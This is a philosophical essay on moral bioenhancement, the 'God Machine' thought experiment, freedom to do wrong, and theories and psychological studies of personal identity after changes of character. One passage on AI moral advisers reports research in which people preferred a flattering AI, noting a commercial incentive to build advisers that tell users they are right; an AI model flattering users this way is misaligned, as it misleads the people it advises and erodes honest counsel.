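The first premise is plausible. In a later restatement, Persson adds that ordinary morality becomes much more demanding when it is revised for a global society whose technology can affect living conditions for centuries. It is less clear that evolved partiality explains the dangers. Sparrow objects in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that war, terrorism and climate change come mostly from economic and political inequality, and that some societies have avoided or controlled such threats for long periods without altering anyone's biology. France and Germany, for example, fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and none since, a change that partiality can't explain, even if it helps to explain the wars.

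Persson and Savulescu support the second premise by claiming that it is much easier to do great harm than equal good. The philosopher John Harris calls this absurd. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that chances to save so many people are very rare, whereas most drivers could drive into a crowd on any day. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if any one card is removed. By this reasoning, a killer destroys a person's whole future, while a rescuer secures only one of the many things that future depends on.

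They make the stronger case in this exchange, but their argument depends only on the claim that a small number of people can do catastrophic harm, not on the comparison. Harris accepts that claim, listing wider access to weapons of mass destruction among the dangers that call for urgent solutions.

The third premise is more doubtful. Persson and Savulescu think people have improved little since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, at least compared with their technology. Yet they quote Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly as the wars of a typical tribal society. Drugs did not produce that difference. Harris credits education, law and public disapproval with dramatically reducing racism over the past century. Persson and Savulescu answer that xenophobia can flare up again, as it did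 in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and that a single outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth.

If one outbreak is enough, however, biomedical enhancement would have to be almost perfect too. Suppose that one person in a million would like to release a deadly engineered virus. In a world of eight billion that makes 8,000 people. If each of them independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is

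1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If moral enhancement cured nine in ten of them, the yearly chance would fall to about 8%, and the cumulative chance would take ten years instead of one to reach 55%. That delay would be valuable, but it would not make people safe. Enhancement would also have to reach people who don't want it. Harris quotes an earlier paper in which Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, which raises the question of who may impose such a change on others.

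Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, raises the difficulty that the people in charge of the programme would also have the failings it was supposed to cure. Sparrow argues that a society with institutions good enough to use the technology well probably wouldn't need it. This problem is serious but perhaps not fatal. Alice is sensible enough at breakfast to ask for help with what she will want at dinner, and a society might likewise decide well in calm years how it will behave in a crisis.

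Some critics thought Persson and Savulescu also wanted to delay cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or reasoning, until people were good enough to be trusted with it. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that such a delay would hold back moral enhancement as well. Persson and Savulescu say they want research on both cognitive and moral enhancement. They admit that biomedical techniques are not imminent and may well arrive too late, and they would be content if education or better reasoning were enough. Their argument is a good reason to do the research, but it gives little reason to expect the research to succeed.

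### What existing drugs have done

Millions of people already take drugs that may affect their moral behaviour. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) reviews experiments on oxytocin and serotonin, two chemicals the body produces naturally.

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding between couples, and researchers can give it as a nasal spray. In 2005, Kosfeld and colleagues tested its effect on trust in a two-player game. An investor chose how much money to give a trustee, who received three times that amount and then decided how much to return. If the investor gave £10, for example, the trustee received £30. Both would gain if the trustee returned £15, but the trustee could also keep everything. Investors who had taken oxytocin gave significantly more than those who had taken a placebo. Later researchers have had trouble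 repeating this result, so it is weak support for any plan to make people more trusting.

Carsten De Dreu and colleagues then found that oxytocin's effects depend on who the other person is. In a 2011 experiment, participants considered dilemmas in which one person had to die to save several others. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference for those who had taken a placebo. In a 2010 group game, oxytocin increased trust and cooperation within the participants' own group. It also made them cooperate less with other groups when doing so helped their own, but it didn't make them hostile to those groups.

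Savulescu and Persson accept that oxytocin alone would not cure conflict between groups. But their argument began with the claim that people care too much about their own group and too little about everyone else, and oxytocin made that failing stronger. This is a bigger problem for their argument than their concession suggests.

The evidence on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, is also mixed. In 2007, Tse and Bond gave people citalopram, an SSRI antidepressant that leaves more serotonin available in the brain, and asked them to split money with someone who had no say. They split it more fairly than people who had not taken the drug. Other researchers lowered people's serotonin by depriving them of tryptophan, which the body uses to make it. These people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both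 do better if neither betrays than if both do. The effect appeared only when tryptophan was low in the first round of testing, so serotonin may help people start cooperating without helping them continue.

In 2008, Molly Crockett and colleagues had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People depleted of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, refused unfair offers more often. More serotonin might therefore make people easier to exploit. But someone who accepts £2 out of £10 might either care little about fairness or be reluctant to take £8 away from the proposer. Crockett and colleagues favoured the second explanation in 2010, suggesting that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others. Whether that counts as moral improvement depends on whether the proposer deserved to lose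 the £8.

These experiments measured choices in games and imaginary dilemmas, usually soon after a change in body chemistry. They show that body chemistry can influence such choices, but not that any drug makes people kinder to their families or more concerned about strangers over years.

### Feeling differently and acting better

Savulescu and Persson imagine a better drug, one that helps people picture the suffering of others. John, an Oxford mathematics professor who likes expensive claret, looks away every day from a woman at his college gate who is begging for 50 pence towards a night's shelter. After he starts taking the drug, he gives her an apple, because he thinks she would spend money unwisely. In their view, he is acting on reasons like anybody else, and the drug has only corrected his moral short-sightedness.

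Sparrow doubts that changing people's feelings makes them morally better, even when it leads to a good act. Whisky might give someone the courage to do the right thing once, and the drug ecstasy can produce compassion, but few people would say that either makes its users more moral. To act for the right reasons, people must respond to the reasons they actually have. Suppose a drug leads John to give an apple to someone who needs it. If he would also press apples on the college porter and on colleagues leaving lunch, the drug has made him generous without making him better at seeing who needs help.

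Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that they use "enhanced sympathy" to mean a capacity to feel more sympathy when there is reason to. A drug that clouded John's judgement wouldn't qualify. This fairly describes what a good drug would do, but it leaves open whether there could be one, and on De Dreu's evidence oxytocin is not such a drug.

It may be easier to remove an obstacle than to add a virtue. Douglas's *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* contrasts a treatment that gives someone a powerful new desire to donate to charity with one that weakens an emotional bias or a temptation to act against their own judgement. The first might override the person they really are, but the second need not restrict their freedom. Sparrow agrees that a drug that reduced rage could make people more responsive to moral reasons, though he notes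 that ordinary sedatives can sometimes do this too.

Even so, removing an obstacle can remove something useful. Suppose we rate the anger of Daniel, the man with the violent temper, from 0 to 10. His anger reaches 8 both when his son spills a glass of milk, which deserves no anger, and when a manager humiliates a junior colleague, which perhaps deserves a 6. A drug that halved his anger would leave it at 4 in both cases, too high for the milk and too low for the manager. No other dose would get both right, because a drug that acts only on the strength of his anger would lower it to the same level in both cases.

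Harris makes this point about aversions in general, drawing on Peter Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Someone who felt no strong aversion to their family's torturer would lack something morality seems to require. Persson and Savulescu agree that people need some anger, partly because it can make offenders change their ways. They rely on a sense of justice to keep that anger proportionate and aimed at the right people. A drug for Daniel's temper would therefore work well only if his sense of justice was already sound, or if something else improved it at the same time.

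The same holds for traits that sound like virtues. Savulescu and Persson point out that cooperativeness and impulse control would make a Nazi more effective, since he might suppress the urge to help people who are suffering. They think adding altruism would prevent this. It probably would in many cases, but altruism that extended only to his own people, as oxytocin's effects seem to, could make him worse.

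The value of some traits depends less on the setting. Enjoying another person's pain for its own sake has few good uses, so this objection would apply much less to a treatment that removed only that pleasure than to a treatment for anger.

### The God Machine

In Savulescu and Persson's best-known thought experiment, set in 2050, a self-teaching computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions through genetically modified brain cells. It can alter these mental states within nanoseconds without anyone noticing, but it doesn't change people's traits.

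In the original version, the machine changes a person's mind once they have formed an intention to murder and will certainly carry it out unless something intervenes. The 2016 version can act slightly earlier. It makes someone change their mind or forget the whole idea as soon as they are about to decide on an atrocity, or immediately after they decide. People can still decide to commit murder in the original version, though they can't carry it out, but in the 2016 version even the decision may be impossible.

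The machine allows lesser wrongs, such as minor lies and infidelity. The 2012 version prevented any act that would have sent someone to prison, so the prisons closed. In 2016, Persson and Savulescu gave murder, torture and rape as examples of what it would stop, and petty theft and tax evasion as examples of what it would allow. Petty theft and tax evasion can both lead to prison in many countries, so the later version is less intrusive. The earlier version might have stopped Daniel from hitting his colleague, but the later one probably would not.

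A woman who never intends an atrocity would notice nothing unusual in her own mind, because the machine would never change it. She would notice that nobody commits murder any more, and she would know why, since people in the story know that the machine exists, although not how often it acts. A man whose murderous plan the machine had just erased would notice nothing strange either. He would feel a natural revulsion at killing and credit it to his moral education.

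Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether the horror they say most people feel at the idea is justified.

### The freedom to fall

Harris objects that an intervention making wrongdoing impossible would leave no room for virtue. As Harris puts it, "There is no virtue in doing what you must." The objection builds on a line from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people can be virtuous only by choosing the good, and that they can choose the good only if they could also choose something else.

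This objection is weak against drugs like John's. Persson and Savulescu point out that some people are kind by nature, and nobody thinks they are less free than cruel people. They add that if people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, a drug that causes someone to act well more often leaves them as free as a naturally good person. If people can't be free when their actions are fully determined, but are in fact free, the drug can't fully determine what they do either. Sparrow objects that people can also lose freedom by coming under someone else's power. But that objection concerns who gives the drug, so it doesn't apply if John decides to take it himself.

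The God Machine is a harder case because it actually makes some choices impossible. Persson and Savulescu borrow an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You consider the reasons and decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism never operates. You couldn't have decided otherwise, yet you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Similarly, a guest who stays in a room because she likes the company stays freely, even if someone has locked the door without her knowing.

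If they are right, the machine does not diminish the virtue of people it never has to stop. Persson and Savulescu concede that it does take away the freedom of those it stops. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they say the God Machine is not moral enhancement, since it undermines freedom. They think it might be justified anyway, because people have to weigh freedom against other things, such as well-being.

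The case for that trade is strong when the freedom lost is the freedom to murder. Persson and Savulescu recall Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, who tells of parents torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to learn about good and evil through such suffering. Harris objects that people need to learn from their moral mistakes, but they could still learn from theft and tax evasion. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes David DeGrazia's similar warning against exaggerating the value of freedom when moral behaviour itself matters so much. It also quotes a critic, Bronstein, who questions whether moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy. But murder victims lose all their freedom, so even someone who cared only about freedom would have a reason to want the machine.

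Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, tries to support Harris with an Aristotelian reading of the objection. Pugh thinks this reading may escape the God Machine argument but still doesn't explain why the freedom to fall should be worth more than the good behaviour that giving it up would bring.

In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, Michael Hauskeller (2017) looks for an answer in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Its teenage narrator, Alex, robs, beats and rapes people for fun. State doctors give him a drug that makes him ill while they show him violent films, until the thought of violence makes him sick. He stops attacking people, but only to avoid the nausea. The treatment also leaves him unable to defend himself and spoils the classical music he loves. Many readers feel that Alex has become less than a person, and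 some suspect that he was in some sense better before. Hauskeller admits that it is hard to see how a world without evil could be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and actually do it, but he still defends the view that the bad can sometimes be better than the good.

Danaher (2018) replies in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* that the argument treats moral freedom as good in itself, when it is more likely what he calls an axiological catalyst, something that changes the value of other things. A gift means more when the giver could have kept the money, and a killing is worse when the killer could have walked away. Suppose, for illustration, that acting freely doubles the value of an act, so a kindness worth 10 becomes worth 20 and a murder worth −100 becomes −200. On these numbers, the freedom to be kind is worth having and the freedom to murder makes things worse. If the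 God Machine left everyday kindness free, as Frankfurt's argument suggests it would, people would keep most of the benefit of freedom and avoid its worst results.

Danaher also argues that moral enhancement need not undermine moral freedom. Alex's case does not show otherwise, because the doctors never improve his motives. They leave his taste for violence intact and punish him whenever he feels it. If he had asked for treatment and come out of it caring about the people he used to hurt, and still able to enjoy his music, much of the horror would disappear. The remaining loss would be his enjoyment of hurting people.

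### Whether blocking a choice makes sense

Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment and What They Reveal*, questions whether such an intervention is intelligible. Philosophers usually explain an intention by a person's desires and beliefs. For example, a man intends to poison his business partner because he wants her dead and believes that poison will kill her. If the machine erases the intention but leaves the desire and the belief in place, he still has the same reasons to poison her, and nothing explains his change of mind. He would presumably form the intention again, and the machine would have to keep erasing it, perhaps hundreds of times a day. If the machine also alters the desire or the belief, it changes his character or his grasp of the facts, which is far more than it was supposed to do.

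Part of this can be answered. People forget plans and sometimes lose heart without knowing why, so a single change of mind would not be baffling, but repeated changes would be harder to explain. A machine that worked reliably on determined people would probably have to alter their motives, which would make it resemble a very precise drug.

Young's point about praise is stronger. In Frankfurt's example nobody knows about the mechanism, and in the locked-room example the guest doesn't know the door is locked, but everyone in the God Machine's world knows about the machine. A man who quarrels bitterly with his brother but doesn't kill him can't be sure whether he decided against it himself or the machine made that decision for him, and neither can his brother. He may deserve credit, as Persson and Savulescu say, but nobody has good grounds for giving it to him. The loss is limited, though, because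 most people don't expect praise for not committing murder.

### Blocking, altering and advising

An AI could also try to improve people's conduct by talking to them. It might recommend the option that best fits the values a person has described, or only ask questions and let the person work out an answer. Either approach would leave more of the decision to the person than the God Machine or John's drug would.

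| Design | What it changes | What it leaves to the person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that blocks choices | The decision to commit an atrocity | All lesser choices, good and bad | Makes nobody better, and makes credit hard to assign |
| A drug or device that alters motives | How strongly the person feels | What to do, given the new feelings | Acts in settings where the old feeling was useful |
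| An AI that recommends | The advice the person hears | Whether to ask and whether to follow it | The person may obey without understanding |
| An AI that only questions | What the person thinks about | The reasoning as well as the decision | Does little for people who already know what is right |

Suppose Daniel hears that a colleague has lied about him and goes to find him. The God Machine does nothing unless Daniel is about to commit a serious enough crime. A drug might leave him only annoyed by the time he arrives. An adviser on his phone could suggest waiting until tomorrow, or ask how he knows the story is true. If that question leads him to discover that the story is false, he has learned something a drug could not have taught him. But the adviser has no effect if he is too angry to look at his phone.

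Persson and Savulescu's point about weakness of will counts against relying on advisers, because many people already know what they ought to do and don't do it. Their clearest example is hormonal treatment that reduces a paedophile's sex drive. It lowers the risk that he will abuse children, and they know of no way of improving his reasoning that works as well, but it also takes away legitimate sexual pleasure.

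An AI adviser comes closest to the methods Harris prefers, education and better reasoning. Sparrow thinks moral education respects learners because teachers must be able to give reasons for what they teach, and a learner with a good counterargument may change the teacher's mind. An AI adviser would meet this standard only if Daniel could sometimes change its advice by arguing with it, though it would become a flatterer if it gave way too easily.

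The experiments on sycophantic AI by Cheng and colleagues are the best evidence here of what such advice does. Participants apologised more often after the AI criticised them than after it flattered them, so AI advice can affect how people try to treat each other, at least for a short time. But they were more willing to use the flattering AI again, so a company that sells moral advice has a reason to tell its customers that they are right.

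Advice would do the least to prevent the danger that prompted the argument. In the earlier example, 8,000 people would like to release a virus, and hardly any of them would ask an AI whether they should. A blocking machine would stop them, but it would have to monitor everyone's mind.

Savulescu and Persson suggest that people could connect themselves to the God Machine voluntarily, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Keeping him tied respected his autonomy even while he begged for release, because he had given the order when he was thinking clearly. Daniel might likewise be glad on a calm morning to give up the power to hit anyone that afternoon, but someone planning a massacre would have no reason to connect.

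## Whether a person remains the same after losing a flaw

Daniel, the man with the violent temper, might let a machine stop him from throwing a punch but refuse a permanent cure, for fear that the calmer, kinder man who came home from the clinic would be somebody else. Whether that fear makes sense depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and on whether that is what really worries him.

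### The same animal or the same brain

Olson gives the simplest answer, that each person is a living human animal and survives for as long as that animal's life goes on. On this view, Daniel was once an embryo that had no thoughts, and he could survive in a permanent coma. No change of character could end his existence, because none would stop his heart or digestion.

One argument for this view runs as follows:

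1. A human animal is sitting in Daniel's chair.
2. That animal thinks, since it has a working brain.
3. Only one thinker is sitting in the chair, and it is Daniel.
4. Therefore, Daniel is that animal.

Opponents usually attack the third premise. A statue and the clay it is made of each weigh ten kilos, but together they still weigh only ten, so perhaps a person and an animal can share thoughts just as harmlessly. Olson replies that Daniel would then have no way of knowing which of the two he was. But Olson's own view also has an awkward result. If surgeons moved Daniel's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another body, most people would expect Daniel to go with it. Olson has to say that Daniel stays behind without a cerebrum while somebody else wakes up with his memories.

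Jeff McMahan's theory fits the transplant case better. McMahan holds that a person is an embodied mind, which lasts as long as enough of the same brain survives and can still produce consciousness. Daniel would therefore go wherever his cerebrum went. He would also survive losing nearly all his memories and character, as does a patient with advanced dementia who can still feel warmth and pain. A drug against rage leaves his brain in place and still conscious, so McMahan and Olson agree that Daniel survives the treatment.

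### How much of the mind must carry over

Other philosophers think that survival depends on psychology, which seems to give Daniel more to fear. Parfit's detailed version of this view, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), starts from direct connections between a person's mind at two times. For example, Daniel remembers what he did yesterday, carries out an intention he formed then, and still has the same beliefs, fears and ambitions.

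Parfit uses "connectedness" to mean that such psychological connections hold, and it comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is a chain of overlapping links of strong connectedness.

The chain is necessary because people forget. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid described an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy. As a young officer, he still remembered the flogging. If identity depended on direct memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. A chain of connections joins all three. On the psychological view, Daniel survives if such a chain, with the right kind of cause, links him to exactly one later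 person.

A cure for his temper would break very few links. The day after treatment he would still remember his wedding, speak English, worry about money and intend to mend the chair. But suppose he likes the result and returns every week for another modification, against envy, cowardice, laziness and so on, and each one preserves 95% of the original connections that are left. After *n* modifications the surviving share is 0.95ⁿ:

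0.95¹³ ≈ 51%

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%

After the fourteenth weekly modification, Daniel is no longer strongly connected to the man who first walked into the clinic. But he keeps 95% of his connections from each week to the next, so the chain of strong connections is unbroken and he is still the same person. That would remain true after a hundred modifications, when less than 1% of the original connections survived.

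The arithmetic depends on large assumptions. It assumes that connections can be counted, that a favourite colour has the same weight as a marriage vow, and that no lost connection ever returns. It also takes the number on a normal day as 100% and ignores ordinary forgetting. Parfit thought that nobody could plausibly define exactly how much connectedness is enough. The pattern of losses also matters. If each modification removed 5% of the original total, rather than 5% of what was left, the tenth would leave Daniel with exactly half and the eleventh would take him below it. If all of them weakened the same few connections, he might stay near 95% throughout.

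This result also makes Daniel's survival depend on the clinic's timetable, which is hard to believe. Eighteen modifications would remove about 60% of the original connections. Daniel would survive if they were spread over eighteen weeks, but if a surgeon made the same changes in one night, the chain would break and a new person would wake up.

### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit would not have been much troubled by this, because he thought people care too much about identity. His best-known argument uses an imaginary operation:

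1. If surgeons moved half of Daniel's brain into a new body and destroyed the other half, and the half was enough to carry his psychology, Daniel would survive.
2. If they moved each half into a different body, both of the resulting people would be related to Daniel just as the single survivor was.
3. Daniel cannot be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. So he is neither.
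4. But this outcome is not as bad for Daniel as death, since a double success cannot be a failure.
5. Therefore, what matters in survival can be present without identity.

David Lewis rejected the third premise and proposed that two people had shared Daniel's body all along, separating only at the operation. This preserves the importance of identity, but it wrongly counts anyone who will later divide as more than one person before the division. Someone could also object to the fourth premise, since the two Daniels would have one wife, one job and one set of children between them. That would make the outcome inconvenient, but Daniel would hardly prefer death to it.

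According to Parfit, psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, whatever causes them. Connectedness comes in degrees, so Daniel can survive fourteen modifications and still lose half of what made survival worth wanting. He might then reasonably care less about the man he will be after the last modification than about the man he will be next week.

This seems too pessimistic for flaws, though. If we only count connections, losing a habit of frightening children is the same kind of loss as forgetting their names. Daniel may be glad to be less connected to his future self if he loses the part he was ashamed of. Which connections he wants to keep depends on what he thinks is important about himself, which the three theories of numerical identity barely address.

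### Losing oneself and still being there

Marya Schechtman's account of narrative identity concerns which traits, actions and experiences are truly someone's own, which is what a teenager means by asking "Who am I?" Schechtman holds that people make a life their own by understanding it as an unfolding story, in which a past quarrel, for example, explains why someone is silent now. The story need not be written down or conscious, but people should be able to explain parts of it when asked. It also has to fit the facts, so a father who was once harsh does not meet this requirement if he tells himself that he has always been gentle.

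DeGrazia combines this account with a biological view of numerical identity close to Olson's. He thinks drugs and therapies that change people's characters almost never threaten their numerical identity, though they may greatly alter their narrative identity.

Most worries about losing oneself seem to concern narrative identity. Daniel's fear is more like coming home after the cure to find that his jokes, his friendships and his reputation at work no longer fit him. If he believed that the cure would end his existence, he would expect his wife to become a widow and his house to pass to his heirs. He would still exist after the loss he fears, though it can be serious and he might need years to recover from it.

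People often express the same worry by saying that the change would be inauthentic, which can mean two things. On one view, people are authentic when they find out what they already are and live accordingly. On the other, which DeGrazia favours, people partly create themselves, and a change is authentic if they choose it freely, based on values they accept on reflection.

The two conceptions conflict in some simple cases. Suppose Daniel's temper is as old and deep as any of his traits, and after long thought he decides to get rid of it. He is betraying his nature by the first standard but exercising his freedom by the second. Now suppose instead that his rages began with a head injury, and his wife secretly puts the drug in his coffee. This meets the first standard because it restores the man he was, but it fails the second because he did not make the change himself.

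Self-creation seems the better standard for deciding whether Daniel may take the drug, since it doesn't require him to keep a trait just because he has long had it. Its weakness is that the values behind his choice came from parents, friends and advertisements, and he might want the drug only because his employer prefers docile staff. DeGrazia can fairly reply that a choice made under such pressure isn't fully free, but that means authentic choices are rarer than they first appear. The other standard, being true to oneself, requires first finding out what the self is, which is difficult. Psychologists have studied how people try to do this, mostly by asking them about someone else.

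### How people judge a change of character

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He survived, but people who knew him said that he had become foul-tempered and was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often used his story to suggest that a large enough change of any kind makes someone a different person.

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested whether the kind of mental change affects whether people think someone is still the same person. In one study, 148 Americans read a story about Jim, who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash. Different readers were told that he had lost different mental faculties, or none, and rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 if he had lost nothing, 2.7 if he could no longer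 recognise objects, and 3.7 if he had lost either his memories of his life or all his desires. It was highest if he had lost his conscience, at 4.8, which is less than one point past neutral.

Jim lost only things worth having, but a second study included the loss of flaws. In it, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that permanently removed a single trait, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different).

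| Trait removed by the pill | Average rating of the change |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Being a jerk | 64.0% |
| Cowardice | 53.5% |
| Craving cigarettes | 38.9% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20.4% |

By this measure, a cure for psychopathy changes people more than the loss of empathy does. Moral traits averaged 60.7%, compared with 39.2% for memories, although some memories also scored highly. Feldman and Wong (2025) report a successful replication in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of related research, adds that both moral improvement and moral decline disrupt perceived identity more than memory loss does.

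Reports from relatives of people who have changed are better evidence than a story about the year 2049. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and honesty, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly damages movement. The relatives rated from 1 to 5 how much the patient was still "the same person underneath". The averages were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered about equally with daily life.

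Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom while controlling for the others. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived change of identity. Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no detectable effect. Relationships had also suffered when patients had changed morally, apparently because the patients no longer seemed like themselves.

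The same relatives gave all these ratings at one time, so an exhausted husband who felt that his wife had become a stranger might have judged her morals more harshly. Strohminger and Nichols tested a model in which the damaged relationship came first, and it fitted less well, but only a survey that followed families from the diagnosis onwards could settle the order. Most of the patients were also getting worse, so the study provides little evidence about someone whose worst trait disappears.

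### Revealing one person or making another

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, compared moral improvement with moral deterioration. Half of 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and half about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then rated whether they agreed more with Art, who thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, or with Bart, who thinks Phineas no longer exists and somebody else has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (full agreement with Art) to 7 (full agreement with Bart), the average was 2.61 after the improvement and 3.26 after the deterioration.

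The size of the change was the same in both stories, so its direction made a difference. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and both averages were on Art's side of the midpoint. Even when Phineas became cruel, most people did not think he had been replaced by a different person.

Tobia found a similar gap with a story of Parfit's. A young Russian socialist, who will one day inherit land, signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. If he does ask, he tells her, she should think of that later self as corrupted and not as him. Tobia gave some participants this story and others a reversed version, in which a young man who wants to keep the land later becomes generous. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversal. This result is harder to interpret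 because Art and Bart also disagreed about whether the wife should keep her promise, and people may have chosen the character whose advice would get the land to the peasants.

People who make these judgements may rely on a belief about the true self, the part of a person that seems to be who they really are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers see a person's true self more in behaviour they think good than in behaviour they think bad. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated their first two studies, which had 130 and 201 participants, with 803 Americans. Participants read about people changing for the better, for the worse or in neutral ways, such as switching computer brands. They rated how much each change reflected the true self on a scale from 0 to 100, giving good changes 68.4, bad changes 54.9 and neutral changes 45.7.

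The pattern did not hold in a story about a boss, where more participants saw the true self in the change for the worse, or in one about a romantic partner, which showed no clear difference. Participants also rated bad changes as reflecting the true self more than the "surface self", meaning what someone has picked up from other people. So observers are more likely to say that Daniel's real self has emerged if he becomes gentle than if he becomes violent, but many would say it in both cases.

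This is consistent with the pill study because the questions differ. Someone can think that a cure for psychopathy changes a man enormously and also that it brings out who he was underneath, as readers often do with Ebenezer Scrooge. People tend to think an improvement reveals who someone already was, but they mostly see a deterioration as something that has happened to the same person. The popular idea that losing a flaw reveals a person, while gaining one replaces them, is therefore about half right.

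The idea affects which traits people are willing to change in themselves. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies with young, healthy people. They were much more reluctant to take a drug for a trait they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than for a less fundamental one, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the full ranking, from reflexes at the bottom to empathy and kindness at the top, and notes that the reason people mentioned most was authenticity. If that is right, it would be hard to persuade people to accept moral enhancement, since it targets the traits they least want to change. Many of them probably also think they are already kind enough.

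The reluctance was easy to remove. When an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest rose and people no longer preferred drugs aimed at less fundamental traits, even though the drug itself had not changed. If a slogan can reverse the conviction that a treatment threatens one's true self, that conviction is evidently not very firm, and companies have an obvious motive to write such slogans.

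### Whether these judgements are evidence about identity

Lee and Feldman also confirmed that judgements about the true self vary with the observer's politics. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how much a change expressed a true self that had always been there. For changes in a conservative direction, such as becoming religious or patriotic, conservatives gave an average rating of 6.63 and liberals 4.89. For changes in a liberal direction, such as coming to support environmental protection, conservatives gave an average of 5.57 and liberals 6.11.

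How a woman's neighbours vote cannot determine whether she is numerically the same woman after finding religion, so judgements about the true self would be very poor evidence of numerical identity. But participants in these studies weren't asked about numerical identity, so the objection doesn't directly apply to Tobia's results, since his participants chose whether a man had changed or had ceased to exist.

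Tobia sees two ways to interpret those results. The direction of a change may be irrelevant to identity, even though it influences people's reactions to Gage and the Russian. In that case, philosophers should stop relying on those reactions. People who say Gage is "no longer Gage" may mean it no more literally than someone who says "I'm not myself today". Alternatively, direction may be part of what identity consists in, so that facts about who someone is depend on facts about value.

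The second option faces a problem when a person changes twice. Suppose that Phineas is kind on Monday, cruel on Tuesday and kind again on Wednesday. If getting worse ends a person and getting better does not, the man on Tuesday is a different person from the man on Monday but the same person as the man on Wednesday. The men on Monday and Wednesday are therefore different people, even though they may be exactly alike and his family would say that they had got the old Phineas back. A defender could accept this, or could say that the direction of change matters only to some other, practical kind of identity. The second reply is much more plausible, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim about numerical identity.

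It is also doubtful that these judgements are specifically about persons. According to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, people also see a wide range of non-human things as essentially good, which suggests a general habit of assuming that things have a hidden, good essence. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports that misanthropes and people in three cultures that emphasise social ties also believe in a good true self. This makes the belief a robust psychological finding, but it could still be a bias.

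The judgements are much more valuable as evidence about relationships. A husband who says that his wife has gone is describing a real loss, even if she is numerically the same person. He can no longer rely on her kindness, and he may have lost most of what he married her for.

### Personality after deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a device that sends electrical pulses. Doctors use it mainly to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. They can adjust the device or turn it off, so if the stimulation changes a patient's character, they can sometimes compare the same patient with and without the change.

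In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man of 62 with advanced Parkinson's disease. When his brain stimulator was on, he could move well but became manic, and medication did not control the mania. When it was off, he was calm and able to make decisions, but too disabled to look after himself. Under all the theories of numerical identity described above, he was the same man throughout, because the animal, the brain and most of his memories and plans persisted. Whether his narrative identity stayed the same is much less clear. The judgements psychologists have collected do not help much either, because the change had no single direction, since stimulation restored his movement but impaired his good sense.

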